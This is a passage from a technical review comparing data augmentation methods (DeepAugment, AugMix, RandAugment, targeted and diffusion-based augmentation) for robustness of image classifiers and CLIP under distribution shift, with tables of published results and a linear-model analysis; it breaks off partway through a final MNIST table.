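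DeepAugment, their own method, distorts photographs by passing them through a neural network that normally outputs a similar image. They used two such networks, one built to compress images and one to sharpen them. For each photograph, a program randomly changes the network's weights and internal signals, such as by setting some to zero, reversing their sign or transposing them. The output usually shows the same object with strange colours and textures. The classifier then trains on both the original and the distorted photographs.

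A plain ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R. The error fell to 58.9% with AugMix, 57.8% with DeepAugment and 53.2% with both. Error on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes hardly changed (7.9% for the plain network and 8.0% with both), so better general accuracy cannot explain the gain. Pretraining on about ten times as many labelled photographs reduced the error on renditions by only 1.1 points.

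Taori and colleagues added these models to their own collection and confirmed the result. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness on ImageNet-R of 11.2 points with a ResNeXt-101 and 10.2 with a ResNet-50, but none on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. They also found that the correlation between corruption robustness and robustness on ImageNet-R rises from 0.35 to 0.76 when they exclude adversarial training and extra data. Among augmentation methods, robustness to synthetic corruptions therefore predicted robustness on renditions quite well.

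Hendrycks and colleagues also tested 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and every treatment that helped with the simulated corruptions in ImageNet-C also helped with the real blur. Their results on two other datasets were much closer to those of Taori and colleagues. One dataset has shopfronts photographed for Google StreetView, with training images from North America. The other has clothes, with test images that differ from the training images in size, viewpoint, zoom or how much of the garment is hidden.

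| Test | Measure | Plain ResNet-50 | AugMix | DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopfronts, ID | Error (lower is better) | 27.2 | 26.6 | 30.5 |
| Shopfronts in France | Error | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 |
| Clothes, ID | Mean average precision (higher is better) | 77.6 | 80.4 | 79.7 |
| Clothes, OOD average | Mean average precision | 55.1 | 57.3 | 56.3 |

Error roughly doubled on French shopfronts whatever the augmentation, and DeepAugment made it worse. On clothes, the out-of-distribution gains were no larger than the in-distribution gains. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that varied augmentation helps with changes in texture and fine image detail but does little for changes in geography. French shopfronts differ from North American ones in architecture and design, and no distortion of a North American photograph reproduces those differences.

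The two groups largely agree on the measurements. ImageNet-R is a natural shift, so the gain there refutes the general claim that synthetic treatments cannot help with natural shifts, but it does not contradict the results on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. The AugMix result is the more relevant one for RandAugment, because the two methods share many operations. That result, a five-point drop in error on renditions, fits the experiments of Cugu and colleagues, where RandAugment improved accuracy on unseen artistic styles by somewhat more than AugMix did.

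ImageNet-R, however, tests more than texture. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that applies shifts gradually to generated images, notes that ImageNet-R's renditions also differ from photographs in shape and perspective. The gains on ImageNet-R therefore cannot show exactly which difference the augmentation addressed.

### Why the same augmentation helps on one dataset and harms on another

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods, including RandAugment, AugMix and AutoAugment. They describe each image by a set of attributes. One attribute is the label, such as the animal's species, and the others, such as the location of the camera, should not affect the answer. Training and test data differ only in how often each combination of attributes occurs. They studied three such differences:

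- **Spurious correlation:** two attributes go together in training but not in testing, as when most zebras stand on grass.
- **Low-data drift:** some values of an attribute are rare in training, such as photographs taken at night.
- **Unseen data shift:** some values never occur in training, such as a new hospital.

On this view, an augmentation works if it produces images that the real data-generating process could have produced with another value of the attribute. Changing the colour of a cube in a computer-generated scene does this when the task is to recognise the cube's shape. An augmentation that varies something else makes the model learn about images it will never be given.

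The results broadly fit this account. Random colour changes were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, two datasets of simple objects in which colour varies. The same changes lowered accuracy on Camelyon17, even though images from its different hospitals vary mainly in staining. Arbitrary colours evidently imitate real stains poorly, and they may hide colour differences that help identify a tumour.

RandAugment, AugMix and AutoAugment gave less consistent results than the standard ImageNet augmentation of crops, flips and mild colour changes. No method was best in every setting. CycleGAN, a network that learns from the training data how to convert images from one attribute value to another, was best under spurious correlation, and pretraining was best under low-data drift. Results also depended on the choice of label. On one dataset of coloured shapes, every method generalised perfectly to unseen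 shapes when the task was to name the colour, but not to unseen colours when the task was to name the shape.

Hand-designed augmentations also did poorly when Wiles and colleagues reduced the training data, whereas pretraining and learned augmentation kept their advantage. This is a concern for fine-tuning, which often uses small datasets. Wiles and colleagues see no way to choose the best method from the dataset alone, without knowing what will change. The models in these experiments were trained on labelled augmented images, so the results do not test a penalty such as functional alignment.

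### Whether CLIP has already seen the unseen domains

CLIP appeared after the study by Taori and colleagues, and *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) traced the model's robustness to the choice of training images. The size of the training set, the use of captions and the form of the training loss had little or no effect.

That finding left open which property of the images matters. CLIP might have learned a more general way of recognising objects from varied photographs, or its training set might have contained many images like those in the tests. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) separated these explanations by training CLIP without renditions. They hand-labelled 19,000 images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, as natural, rendition or ambiguous.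 They then used two classifiers based on these labels to sort 200 million LAION images, with thresholds strict enough that about 98% of the selected images were of the right kind. This produced sets of 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

They trained CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on mixtures of the same total size. They also removed misplaced images from the test sets, since at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R and several other sets were of the wrong kind. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned sets.

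| Training images (57 million) | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half. The drop was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign that a larger collection of photographs would make up for it. An earlier study had removed only images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 11 million renditions remained in that study's training set.

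On shifts between photographs (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet), however, CLIP trained on natural images alone had the same effective robustness as CLIP trained on the ordinary mixture. Seeing sketches and paintings in training thus accounts for most of CLIP's robustness to them, but not for its robustness to new photographs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) adds that CLIP generalises to an unseen domain only if its training data cover a variety of other domains.

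In functional alignment, surrogate OOD samples only have to help preserve what CLIP can already do, whereas the networks that Taori and colleagues tested had to learn robustness from the altered images. RandAugment images might help without looking like sketches, if changes to the model that damage its response to sketches also affect its response to the altered photographs. The correlations that Taori and colleagues found do not test that possibility, but they do count against expecting the same images to teach CLIP about a domain it has never seen.

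*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) examines that harder case by making CLIP forget some domains before testing it. Its results suggest that genuinely unseen data call for different robust fine-tuning methods. It also warns that forcing a pretrained model to respond identically to every domain could erase useful features it learned from the differences between domains. A strong functional consistency penalty carries a similar risk, but only for the differences that RandAugment can make.

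### Which conclusions from 2020 still hold

The advice to control for ID accuracy still holds, but a single line fitted to ImageNet models is not a fair baseline for CLIP, because ImageNet's test set is only partly ID for a model trained on web images. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023) instead predict OOD accuracy from several ID test sets that together cover the training data of all the models. CLIP-like models then lose much of their apparent advantage.

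Labelling errors can matter just as much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected the labels of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that classifiers find difficult. With the corrected labels, the average effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models rose from −3.7 to +2.1 points, which changed the conclusion from less robust than expected to more robust. The images had originally been selected using CLIP, so the wrong labels may have lowered the scores of CLIP-like models in particular. Differences of one or two points in ρ are weak evidence unless someone has checked the labels.

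The value of varied pretraining data is now much clearer, and Taori and colleagues' description of its benefits as small and inconsistent is no longer accurate. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compares pretraining with augmentation on three natural shifts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | iWildCam | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
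| From scratch, standard augmentation | 48.2 | 26.2 | 72.1 |
| From scratch, AugMix | 51.9 | 29.9 | 74.1 |
| Pretrained, standard augmentation | 64.2 | 47.3 | 88.0 |
| Pretrained, AugMix | 65.6 | 50.0 | 88.7 |

Pretraining added 16 to 21 points. AugMix added two to four points to networks trained from scratch and about one to three to pretrained ones. Augmentation therefore still helps a little on real shifts after pretraining, but less than it does without pretraining. These are raw accuracies, so some of the gain may come from better classifiers in general, as it did for RandAugment on ImageNet-V2. The same may be true of the improvements that Yuan and colleagues report on iWildCam and FMoW, which are also natural shifts.

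Robustness does transfer from synthetic to natural shifts in some cases, including renditions and real blur. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) also found a strong correlation between simulated corruptions and real bad weather and darkness in street scenes. Training on more elaborate synthetic images can help too. In *CNS-Bench*, fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on equal parts ImageNet photographs and generated images with shifts improved accuracy on a real shifted dataset, with no significant loss on ImageNet. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that every augmentation that produced at least some images close to the originals beat plain training in overall robustness. However, most of its tests use corruptions or adversarial attacks, and only PACS and Office-Home involve a natural change of domain.

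The 2020 evidence against generic augmentation still holds for shifts in how people choose, arrange and photograph objects. No comparable result has overturned the findings on ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, which contain shifts of this kind.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that web-scale training sets already contain plenty of blurred and compressed images, so most ImageNet-C corruptions are no longer OOD for models trained on them. The paper introduces six new distortions designed to be OOD for such models, but the best models now match or beat the best human observers even on these. RandAugment's milder operations, such as a 9° tilt or a modest change in brightness, are probably even closer to what CLIP was trained on. A penalty on those images may therefore keep the model's behaviour stable on ordinary photographs while testing very little of its behaviour on unfamiliar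 ones.

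## The case for augmentations designed for a particular shift

RandAugment applies the same operations to every dataset, but people who collect images often know something about how the next batch will differ. Pathologists know that laboratories stain tissue differently, for example, and ecologists know that a new camera trap will have a new background. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, argue that augmentation should use this knowledge. They propose targeted augmentation, which varies the features that are misleading under a known shift and keeps the useful ones.

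### Four kinds of feature

Gao and colleagues describe an image as x = f(x_obj, x_noise, x_d:robust, x_d:spu), a function of four kinds of features that differ in whether they are related to the label y and whether they are related to the domain d.

| Feature | Related to the label? | Related to the domain? | Camera-trap example | Augmentation that varies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, x_obj | Yes | No | The animal's appearance | None |
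| Noise, x_noise | No | No | Which way the animal faces | Generic |
| Domain-dependent and useful, x_d:robust | Yes | Yes | Habitat, such as savanna or forest | Domain-invariant |
| Domain-dependent and misleading, x_d:spu | No | Yes | Whether there are two trees or three | Domain-invariant and targeted |

Habitat helps identify animals even at new cameras. For example, wild African elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests. Habitat is most useful when the animal is blurred or half hidden. Earlier work usually treated only the object features as worth learning. Domain-invariant augmentation tries to vary everything that differs between domains, which removes the information about habitat.

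The answers in the table hold for the whole population of domains, but in a small sample of cameras, a misleading feature can correlate with the label by chance. If the only camera that records elephants has three trees in view, a classifier can learn that three trees mean an elephant.

Gao and colleagues count RandAugment as generic, but its brightness and colour operations also vary features that differ between cameras. Conclusions about purely generic augmentation therefore apply to RandAugment only approximately.

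### Why more images do not make up for too few domains

Gao and colleagues analyse a linear model of the problem. Each domain has a set of useful attributes, μ_robust, and a set of misleading ones, μ_spu. Both come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². An image shows these attributes with added noise of variance σ², and the label is a number:

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + ε

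The misleading attributes do not appear in this formula, so an ideal model would ignore them. The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² is above 1 when domains differ from each other more than images within a domain do. The analysis assumes unlimited images from each of D training domains and a model fitted by least squares.

To see what goes wrong, suppose there are only two domain-dependent features, habitat and a fallen log, and y equals the habitat value. One training camera overlooks a savanna with a log in view (+1, +1), and the other overlooks a forest with no log (−1, −1). With σ² = 0.1, least squares gives the following weights and average predictions.

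| Augmentation | Weight on habitat | Weight on log | Savanna with log (training camera) | Savanna without log (new camera) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or generic | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.952 | 0 |
| Domain-invariant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted | 0.909 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

The correct answer is 1 in both places. In the training data the log is exactly as informative as the habitat, so the model splits the weight equally between them, and at the new camera the two halves cancel. A million more photographs from the same two cameras would not change this, nor would flipping the animals. Targeted augmentation adds and removes logs at random, which leaves habitat as the only reliable feature. The weight on habitat is slightly below 1 because the model's habitat input is noisy. Targeted augmentation does slightly worse at the training camera because the log was helpful there.

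A third camera, in a savanna without a log, would also have separated the two features, but with hundreds of misleading features, it would take hundreds of cameras. Gao and colleagues call the problem underspecified when D, the number of training domains (here, cameras), is smaller than p_dom, the number of domain-dependent features.

Their four theorems concern the expected excess risk, the average squared error in new domains beyond that of the best possible linear model. Let p_robust be the number of useful domain-dependent features, and let

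C = τ²γ²‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²)

which is the cost of ignoring the domain-dependent features altogether.

1. Without augmentation, if D < p_dom, the excess risk is at least C(1 − D/p_dom). Generic augmentation has the same bound, because with unlimited images it produces exactly the same model.
2. With targeted augmentation, the excess risk is at most C[1/D + 2(p_robust + 2) ln(4Dp_robust) / (D(1 + γ²r)²)]. This requires γ² > 1 and, for some r between 0 and 1, D > 2(p_robust + 2) ln(4Dp_robust) / (1 − r)².
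3. Targeted augmentation has a lower expected risk than no augmentation if γ² > 1, p_robust < p_dom / [4 ln(2p_dom)(1 + γ⁴/(γ² − 1)²)], and D lies between 4γ⁴(p_robust + 2) ln(2p_dom)/(γ² − 1)² and p_dom − 4(p_robust + 2) ln(2p_dom).
4. With domain-invariant augmentation, the excess risk is exactly C, however many domains there are.

The first bound holds because the attributes of D domains can vary in at most D directions, so the model learns nothing about the other p_dom − D. On average, those directions contain a fraction 1 − D/p_dom of the useful signal. With targeted augmentation, the model has to learn about only p_robust features instead of p_dom.

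Gao and colleagues ran simulations with 5 useful and 500 misleading features, τ² = 1 and σ² = 0.1. If ‖β_robust‖² = 1, then C is 0.91. For 250 training domains, close to the 243 cameras in iWildCam's training set, the theorems give an excess risk of at least 0.46 without augmentation, at most 0.03 with targeted augmentation and exactly 0.91 with domain-invariant augmentation. The third theorem applies only for 240 to 311 domains at these settings, but the advantage also held outside that range in the simulations.

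Generic augmentation made no difference in simulations with 100,000 images. With 5,000 images, it reduced the error in both old and new domains because it kept the model from memorising individual images. Fine-tuning sets are often small, so generic methods such as RandAugment may help there in the same way. Targeted augmentation still did clearly better than generic augmentation in the simulations with fewer than 1,000 domains.

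The theorems compare ideal versions of each augmentation. They assume that a program can replace every misleading feature without changing anything else, which no real program does.

### Pasting animals and varying stains

Gao and colleagues tested one targeted augmentation on each of three datasets.

On iWildCam, a program cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty photograph from a training camera that has recorded the same species. This changes the trees and rocks but roughly preserves the habitat. The method needs outlines of the animals, which other researchers had already produced with detection software, and many empty photographs, which make up about 48,000 of the 130,000 training photographs.

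On Camelyon17, the augmentation converts each pixel's colour into amounts of stain, changes those amounts slightly at random and converts them back to colour, leaving the shapes of the cells unchanged.

The third dataset, BirdCalls, is new and contains 4,897 five-second recordings from 12 microphones in Hawaii, the north-eastern United States and the south-western Amazon. The classifier works on spectrograms, images that show the frequencies in a sound over time. The program cuts a bird call out of one spectrogram and pastes it into that of a birdless recording from the same region, so that regional sounds such as insects stay in the background. It then varies the colours to imitate different microphone volumes.

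The table gives results on unseen cameras, an unseen hospital and unseen microphones.

| Dataset and measure | No augmentation | Best generic augmentation | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 30.2 | 33.3 (RandAugment) | 36.5 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.2 | 75.3 (RandAugment) | 90.5 |
| BirdCalls, macro F1 | 27.8 | 31.8 (random frequency filters) | 37.8 |

Targeted augmentation beat the best generic method by 3.2, 15.2 and 6.0 points, but generic methods provided about half of the total improvement on iWildCam and about 40% on the other two datasets. RandAugment alone added ten points on Camelyon17. The choice of generic method mattered, because CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image into another, lowered the score on iWildCam and Camelyon17, and a common audio augmentation lowered it by five points on BirdCalls.

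On iWildCam, RandAugment raised macro F1 at the training cameras from 46.5 to 48.9, and its gain at new cameras was about what that improvement predicts. But pasting animals added effective robustness, because it raised performance at new cameras above what performance at the training cameras predicts. Taori and colleagues also found that RandAugment improved accuracy on ImageNet-V2 but not effective robustness.

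On Camelyon17, colour changes based on the chemistry of the stains raised accuracy, while the arbitrary colour changes that Wiles and colleagues tried lowered it.

Gao and colleagues then tested whether keeping the useful features mattered. Macro F1 at new cameras fell from 36.5 to 34.7 when they pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, and macro F1 for bird calls fell from 37.8 to 33.7 when they pasted the calls into recordings from any region. Both versions still beat every generic method, so most of the gain came from varying the background at all, and a smaller part from matching it to the habitat. Erasing habitat hurt performance much less than the fourth theorem might suggest, probably because the animal itself is visible in many photographs.

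The gains were much smaller with CLIP. Fine-tuning CLIP ViT-L/14 without augmentation gave 43.5 on iWildCam and 96.0% on Camelyon17, already better than the smaller networks with targeted augmentation. Pasting animals raised the iWildCam score to 45.5, and varying the stains raised the Camelyon17 score to 97.1%. Yuan and colleagues reached 45.4 on iWildCam with plain fine-tuning of the same model, so a two-point gain is within the range of differences between training set-ups. Gao and colleagues did not test RandAugment with CLIP, so it is unclear whether targeted augmentation still outperforms generic augmentation in a strong pretrained model.

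None of these experiments tried pasted animals or altered stains in a penalty such as functional alignment.

### Augmentation as a simulated intervention

*Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) gives a causal account of what a well-designed augmentation does. In its example, a hidden factor such as the country affects both the landscape and which animal is present, so cows appear in pastures and camels in deserts. The landscape produces some features of the image, h_d, and the animal produces others, h_y. The most direct way to break the link between landscape and animal would be to intervene, for example by moving a cow to a desert and photographing it.

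An augmentation can simulate the intervention if

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

where f produces the image and do(h_d) means setting the domain features at random. In other words, altering the finished photograph must give the same result as changing the scene first and then taking the photograph. Rotating a handwritten digit meets this condition when the domains differ only in rotation. Pasting a zebra onto another background comes fairly close. RandAugment's solarize operation does not, since no ordinary camera or location inverts only the bright tones.

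Ilse and colleagues also propose a way to choose augmentations without expert knowledge, based on the idea that a good augmentation destroys information about the domain. For each of ten candidates, they train a classifier on altered training images to identify the domain of an image. They select the augmentation whose classifier is least accurate on held-out images, along with any others within its standard error.

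The method worked well on digits rotated by 0°, 30°, 60° or 90°, with one angle left out of training. The domain classifier's accuracy was 65% with random rotation and at least 89% with every other candidate augmentation. Training with random rotation raised accuracy at the unseen angle from 85.7% to 95.9%.

On PACS, the method selected changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. With AlexNet, these raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 74.9%, and accuracy on sketches from 54.1% to 72.2%. But these gains are weak evidence for the selection method, because the domain classifier gave little reason to choose colour changes. Its accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 97.0% with all ten candidates, and horizontal flips missed selection by less than 0.1 points.

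Using all ten augmentations together lowered accuracy on PACS to 58.8%, well below plain training. Ilse and colleagues attribute this to combinations that destroy features of the object. They add that random rotation alone was harmful on PACS, because people and animals in pictures are usually upright. An augmentation can therefore remove useful evidence even when it preserves the label, as rotating a picture of a horse does. RandAugment is milder at its usual settings, but it also applies useful and harmful operations without distinguishing between them.

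Ilse and colleagues treat every feature that the domain produces as misleading, whereas Gao and colleagues keep some of them. The two approaches could lead to different choices on iWildCam. Pasting animals onto any background hides the camera's identity more thoroughly than pasting them only onto backgrounds from the same habitat, so someone using the domain classifier to choose between them would probably pick the first method, even though it gave worse results.

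### Editing photographs with image generators

Pasting programs can only reuse backgrounds that someone has photographed. Image generators can alter a scene from a written description. Dunlap, Umino and colleagues (2023), in *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation*, use one in a method called ALIA:

1. A captioning model describes the images in the dataset.
2. GPT-4 condenses a sample of 200 captions into fewer than ten descriptions of settings, such as "in a forest in the dark", without naming the class.
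3. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, edits the training photographs to match the descriptions. The edited images keep their original labels.
4. Two filters remove failed edits. CLIP rejects images that no longer show the right kind of subject. A classifier trained on the original photographs rejects images that it labels with high confidence. If its answer is right, the edit probably changed too little, and if it is wrong, the edit probably changed the species.

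Dunlap and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on about 6,000 iWildCam photographs in seven classes and tested it on photographs from two new locations. They also used CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with no deliberate shift between training and test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Addition to the training set | iWildCam subset | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 69.2 |
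| CutMix | 77.6 | 69.2 |
| RandAugment | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| Images generated from text alone | 75.6 | 70.6 |
| ALIA | 84.9 | 72.2 |
| Real photographs | 74.1 | 73.8 |

On the camera-trap images, ALIA beat RandAugment by 12 points and also beat adding about 2,200 real photographs. However, the descriptions ALIA used came from empty photographs of the two test locations, while the added real photographs came from other places. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of ALIA's lead over real data. The test is also narrow, since more than half of its photographs show impalas. On CUB, where there was no new setting to imitate, RandAugment did slightly better than ALIA.

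The results also depend on the editing software. A different editor often made the photographs look airbrushed or erased much of their original detail, and accuracy on the iWildCam subset with that editor was 76.2%, slightly below CutMix. Dunlap and colleagues also report in their code repository that they had to rerun their experiments because of a bug in how the program saved models, and that traditional augmentation then overtook ALIA on CUB.

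A third experiment used no information about the test images. In the Waterbirds training set, every landbird appears in front of a forest and every waterbird in front of water, while the test set mixes birds and backgrounds evenly. ALIA took its descriptions from the training images and applied them to images of both kinds of bird. Accuracy averaged over the two classes was about seven points higher than with the other augmentations. The training set already contained the necessary backgrounds, but each appeared with only one kind of bird. Pasting animals between images from different cameras uses existing backgrounds in a similar way.

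Later work has tried to make the edits more useful. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that ALIA never checks how its images affect the classifier, and uses feedback from the classifier to guide the descriptions. It reports better accuracy than ALIA with fewer generated images. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) studies camouflaged object detection. A written description was enough when the generator could already depict the target correctly; otherwise, the generator needed fine-tuning on a few examples from the new domain. Generated images consistently beat traditional augmentation, provided that the synthetic camouflage represented the real camouflage well.

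Generators therefore reduce the work of designing an augmentation, but they are likely to be least reliable on specialised images that were rare in their training data, such as tissue slides. They are also slower than RandAugment. Making two edits of each photograph in the iWildCam subset took seven hours.

### How much a user has to know

Targeted augmentation seems to require images from the new hospital or camera, which nobody has in domain generalisation. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a practical version of this objection, that each new dataset needs an expert and a fresh analysis. Pasting animals requires outlines of them, and varying stains requires knowledge of staining chemistry.

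Their own method needs no expert because it uses unlabelled images from the target domain. It takes the Fourier transforms of a training image and a target image and mixes their amplitudes, but keeps the training image's phases. Like the adversarial search of Volpi and colleagues, it uses the gradients of the model's loss, in this case to identify the frequencies the model relies on most and mix those most strongly. It also blends in some of the target image's pixels to restore detail.

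Wang and colleagues report gains over the best generic method of 2.1 points on iWildCam, 4.2 on Camelyon17, 5.6 on BirdCalls and 9.3 on a set of galaxy images. They also report better results than the hand-designed augmentations. If so, varying the stains can have beaten the best generic method by at most 4.2 points in their Camelyon17 experiments, far less than the 15.2 points Gao and colleagues found. Wang and colleagues compared against a broader set of generic methods, including other methods that mix Fourier amplitudes. How much targeting helps therefore depends heavily on the generic method used for comparison.

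The same team's earlier method, in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), mixes amplitudes at random, without the gradients. It gained between 3.0 and 9.1 points on the same four datasets, although it was compared with fewer other methods. Access to target images may therefore matter more than how they are mixed. Both are domain adaptation methods that need images from the new domain, so they cannot help before the new camera has taken any photographs.

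Gao and colleagues' augmentations use no images from the test domains. They require only a rough idea of what will change, which people who run camera traps or pathology laboratories usually have. When the training data cover several domains, users can also compare them, for example to see that stain colour varies between hospitals while the signs of a tumour remain informative.

Augmentations can also help when they are designed with only partial knowledge of the shift. Ilse and colleagues ran a simulation with five domain features and five features caused by the label. Augmenting at least three of the domain features gave a lower error than plain training, even when the augmentation also disturbed some of the features caused by the label. The less careful pasting on iWildCam also beat RandAugment, even though it ignored habitat.

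This reply has limits, because Gao and colleagues chose their augmentations for well-studied datasets whose main shifts other researchers had already described. Someone facing a new problem could guess wrong, for instance by varying the stain when the new hospital's scanner produces blurrier images. They also chose settings for the image datasets using data from additional held-out cameras and another hospital, which a user may not have. A user with only one training domain has no other domain to compare it with and has to rely entirely on outside knowledge.

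Whether a feature is useful also depends on where the model will run. Habitat is a good guide to species as long as new cameras are placed in familiar kinds of habitat. Pasting animals only where their species already occurs could do harm if a species spreads into a new habitat, because the training images would never show it there.

Designing augmentations for a particular shift is most practical for narrow tasks such as monitoring wildlife or reading pathology slides. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet for general use may be given sketches, unusual viewpoints and unfamiliar backgrounds, and no single augmentation covers them all. Generic augmentation is easier to justify for such a model, even though its benefits are smaller and less predictable.

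## Whether stronger augmentation helps or destroys useful information

Stronger generic augmentation covers more of the ways an unseen domain might differ from the training data, but it is more likely to remove the features that identify an image's class. Researchers disagree about which effect is larger at practical strengths, and about what a model should learn from an image that has lost those features.

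### Wider ranges on five datasets

Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues argue for strong augmentation in *Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations* (2023). They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 with DomainBed's procedure, leaving out one domain at a time. Besides PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, they used VLCS (five classes across four collections, mostly of real photographs) and Terra Incognita (ten animal classes at four camera-trap locations).

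The weak augmentation consists of flips, crops and slight colour changes, and the other methods add stronger operations. "Wide" TrivialAugment is Müller and Hutter's version with larger ranges. The "wider" version raises the limits on colour, contrast and sharpness changes tenfold and can shift a picture by 224 pixels, enough to move a typical training image completely out of the frame. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains in per cent, with average ID accuracy in the last column.

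| Augmentation | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average | ID average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 | – |
| RandAugment | 86.1 | 78.7 | 67.8 | 44.7 | 44.0 | 64.3 | 84.2 |
| AutoAugment | 85.8 | 78.7 | 68.4 | 48.0 | 43.7 | 64.9 | 83.9 |
| TrivialAugment, wide | 85.5 | 78.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 43.8 | 64.7 | 84.4 |
| TrivialAugment, wider | 85.6 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 48.3 | 43.7 | 65.0 | 84.0 |

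RandAugment gained 1.9 points on PACS and lost 3.1 on Terra Incognita, so its average hardly changed. The widest ranges gave the best average, but it was only 0.1 points above AutoAugment's. The figures for weak augmentation come from earlier papers, which is another reason to give small differences little weight.

Going from wide to wider augmentation ranges raised average OOD accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered ID accuracy by 0.4 points. These changes are tiny, but they are in the direction we would expect if unseen domains need stronger augmentation. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues describe the ID ranking as the exact reverse of the OOD ranking, but it isn't, because wide TrivialAugment beats RandAugment on both ID and OOD accuracy.

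The Terra Incognita results also show that augmentation strength depends on more than the width of the ranges. RandAugment did worst at unseen locations, although its ranges are much narrower than those of the wider version of TrivialAugment. One possible reason is that TrivialAugment applies a single operation, often a mild one, whereas RandAugment usually applies two. The problem was not visible in ID accuracy, since RandAugment had the highest accuracy of the four stronger methods on new photographs from the training locations (91.2%).

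### Rejecting spoilt images

The wider ranges inevitably produce some useless pictures, so Aminbeidokhti and colleagues added a filter. For each training image x, the program makes a weak version and a strong version. It trains on the strong one only if

R(strong) ≥ R(weak)

and otherwise uses the weak one. The reward for a version x̃ is

R(x̃) = (1 − λ)R_div − λR_con

In the simpler form of the method, R_div is the current model's loss on x̃ with the original label, and R_con is the loss of a second model whose weights are a slowly updated moving average of the current model's. The program therefore favors images that give the current model a high loss but that the averaged model can still classify. Another form uses classifiers that predict the image's domain instead of its class.

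The constant λ sets the balance between difficulty and recognisability. The losses in this example are invented, but they show how much the choice of λ matters.

| Version of the image | Current model's loss | Averaged model's loss | R, λ = 0.2 | R, λ = 0.5 | R, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Strong, recognisable | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.30 | −0.24 |
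| Strong, unrecognisable | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.76 | −0.10 | −1.96 |

With λ = 0.5, the rule keeps the useful strong image and rejects the useless one. With λ = 0.2, it accepts both because it mostly rewards difficulty. With λ = 0.8, it rejects both. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tried these three values and chose among them using held-out images from the training domains.

Both forms of rejection raised the OOD average from 65.0% to 65.2%, and the ID average rose from 84.0% to 84.5%. The best variant reached 67.0% on OOD data, but it also used the averaged model as the final classifier. Most of its gain therefore came from averaging weights. Averaging was not tested without rejection, so it is unclear whether rejection contributed anything to that result.

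The evidence for filtering is slightly stronger in a test with a vision transformer on PACS. TrivialAugment lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 83.8%, and rejection with domain labels brought it to 85.4%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Filtering also makes each training step 60% to 90% slower.

*Sample-aware RandAugment* (2025) scores the difficulty of each original image during training and adjusts the augmentation accordingly. It alternates between two augmentation policies because focusing only on hard images can lead to overfitting on them.

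### Augmentations that undo one another

Strong random changes could cause harm even when every image remains recognisable. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, argue that what a model learns from one altered copy can erase what it learned from another. Their explanation concerns the gradient, the direction in which an image would move the model's weights. If an operation changes an image x by δ, the new gradient is approximately

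g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + Jδ

where J describes how the gradient responds to changes in the image. More varied changes make the gradients point in more varied directions, so updates are more likely to conflict. The approximation is only accurate for small δ, however, and strong augmentation makes δ large.

In an MNIST experiment, researchers trained a model on digits rotated by 45°, trained it again on the same digits at another angle, and measured its accuracy at the first angle. They also counted how often the gradients for the two angles had opposite signs.

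| Difference between the angles | Accuracy at the first angle | Weights with opposite gradient signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 98.7% | 26.1% |
| 20° | 96.5% | 29.0% |
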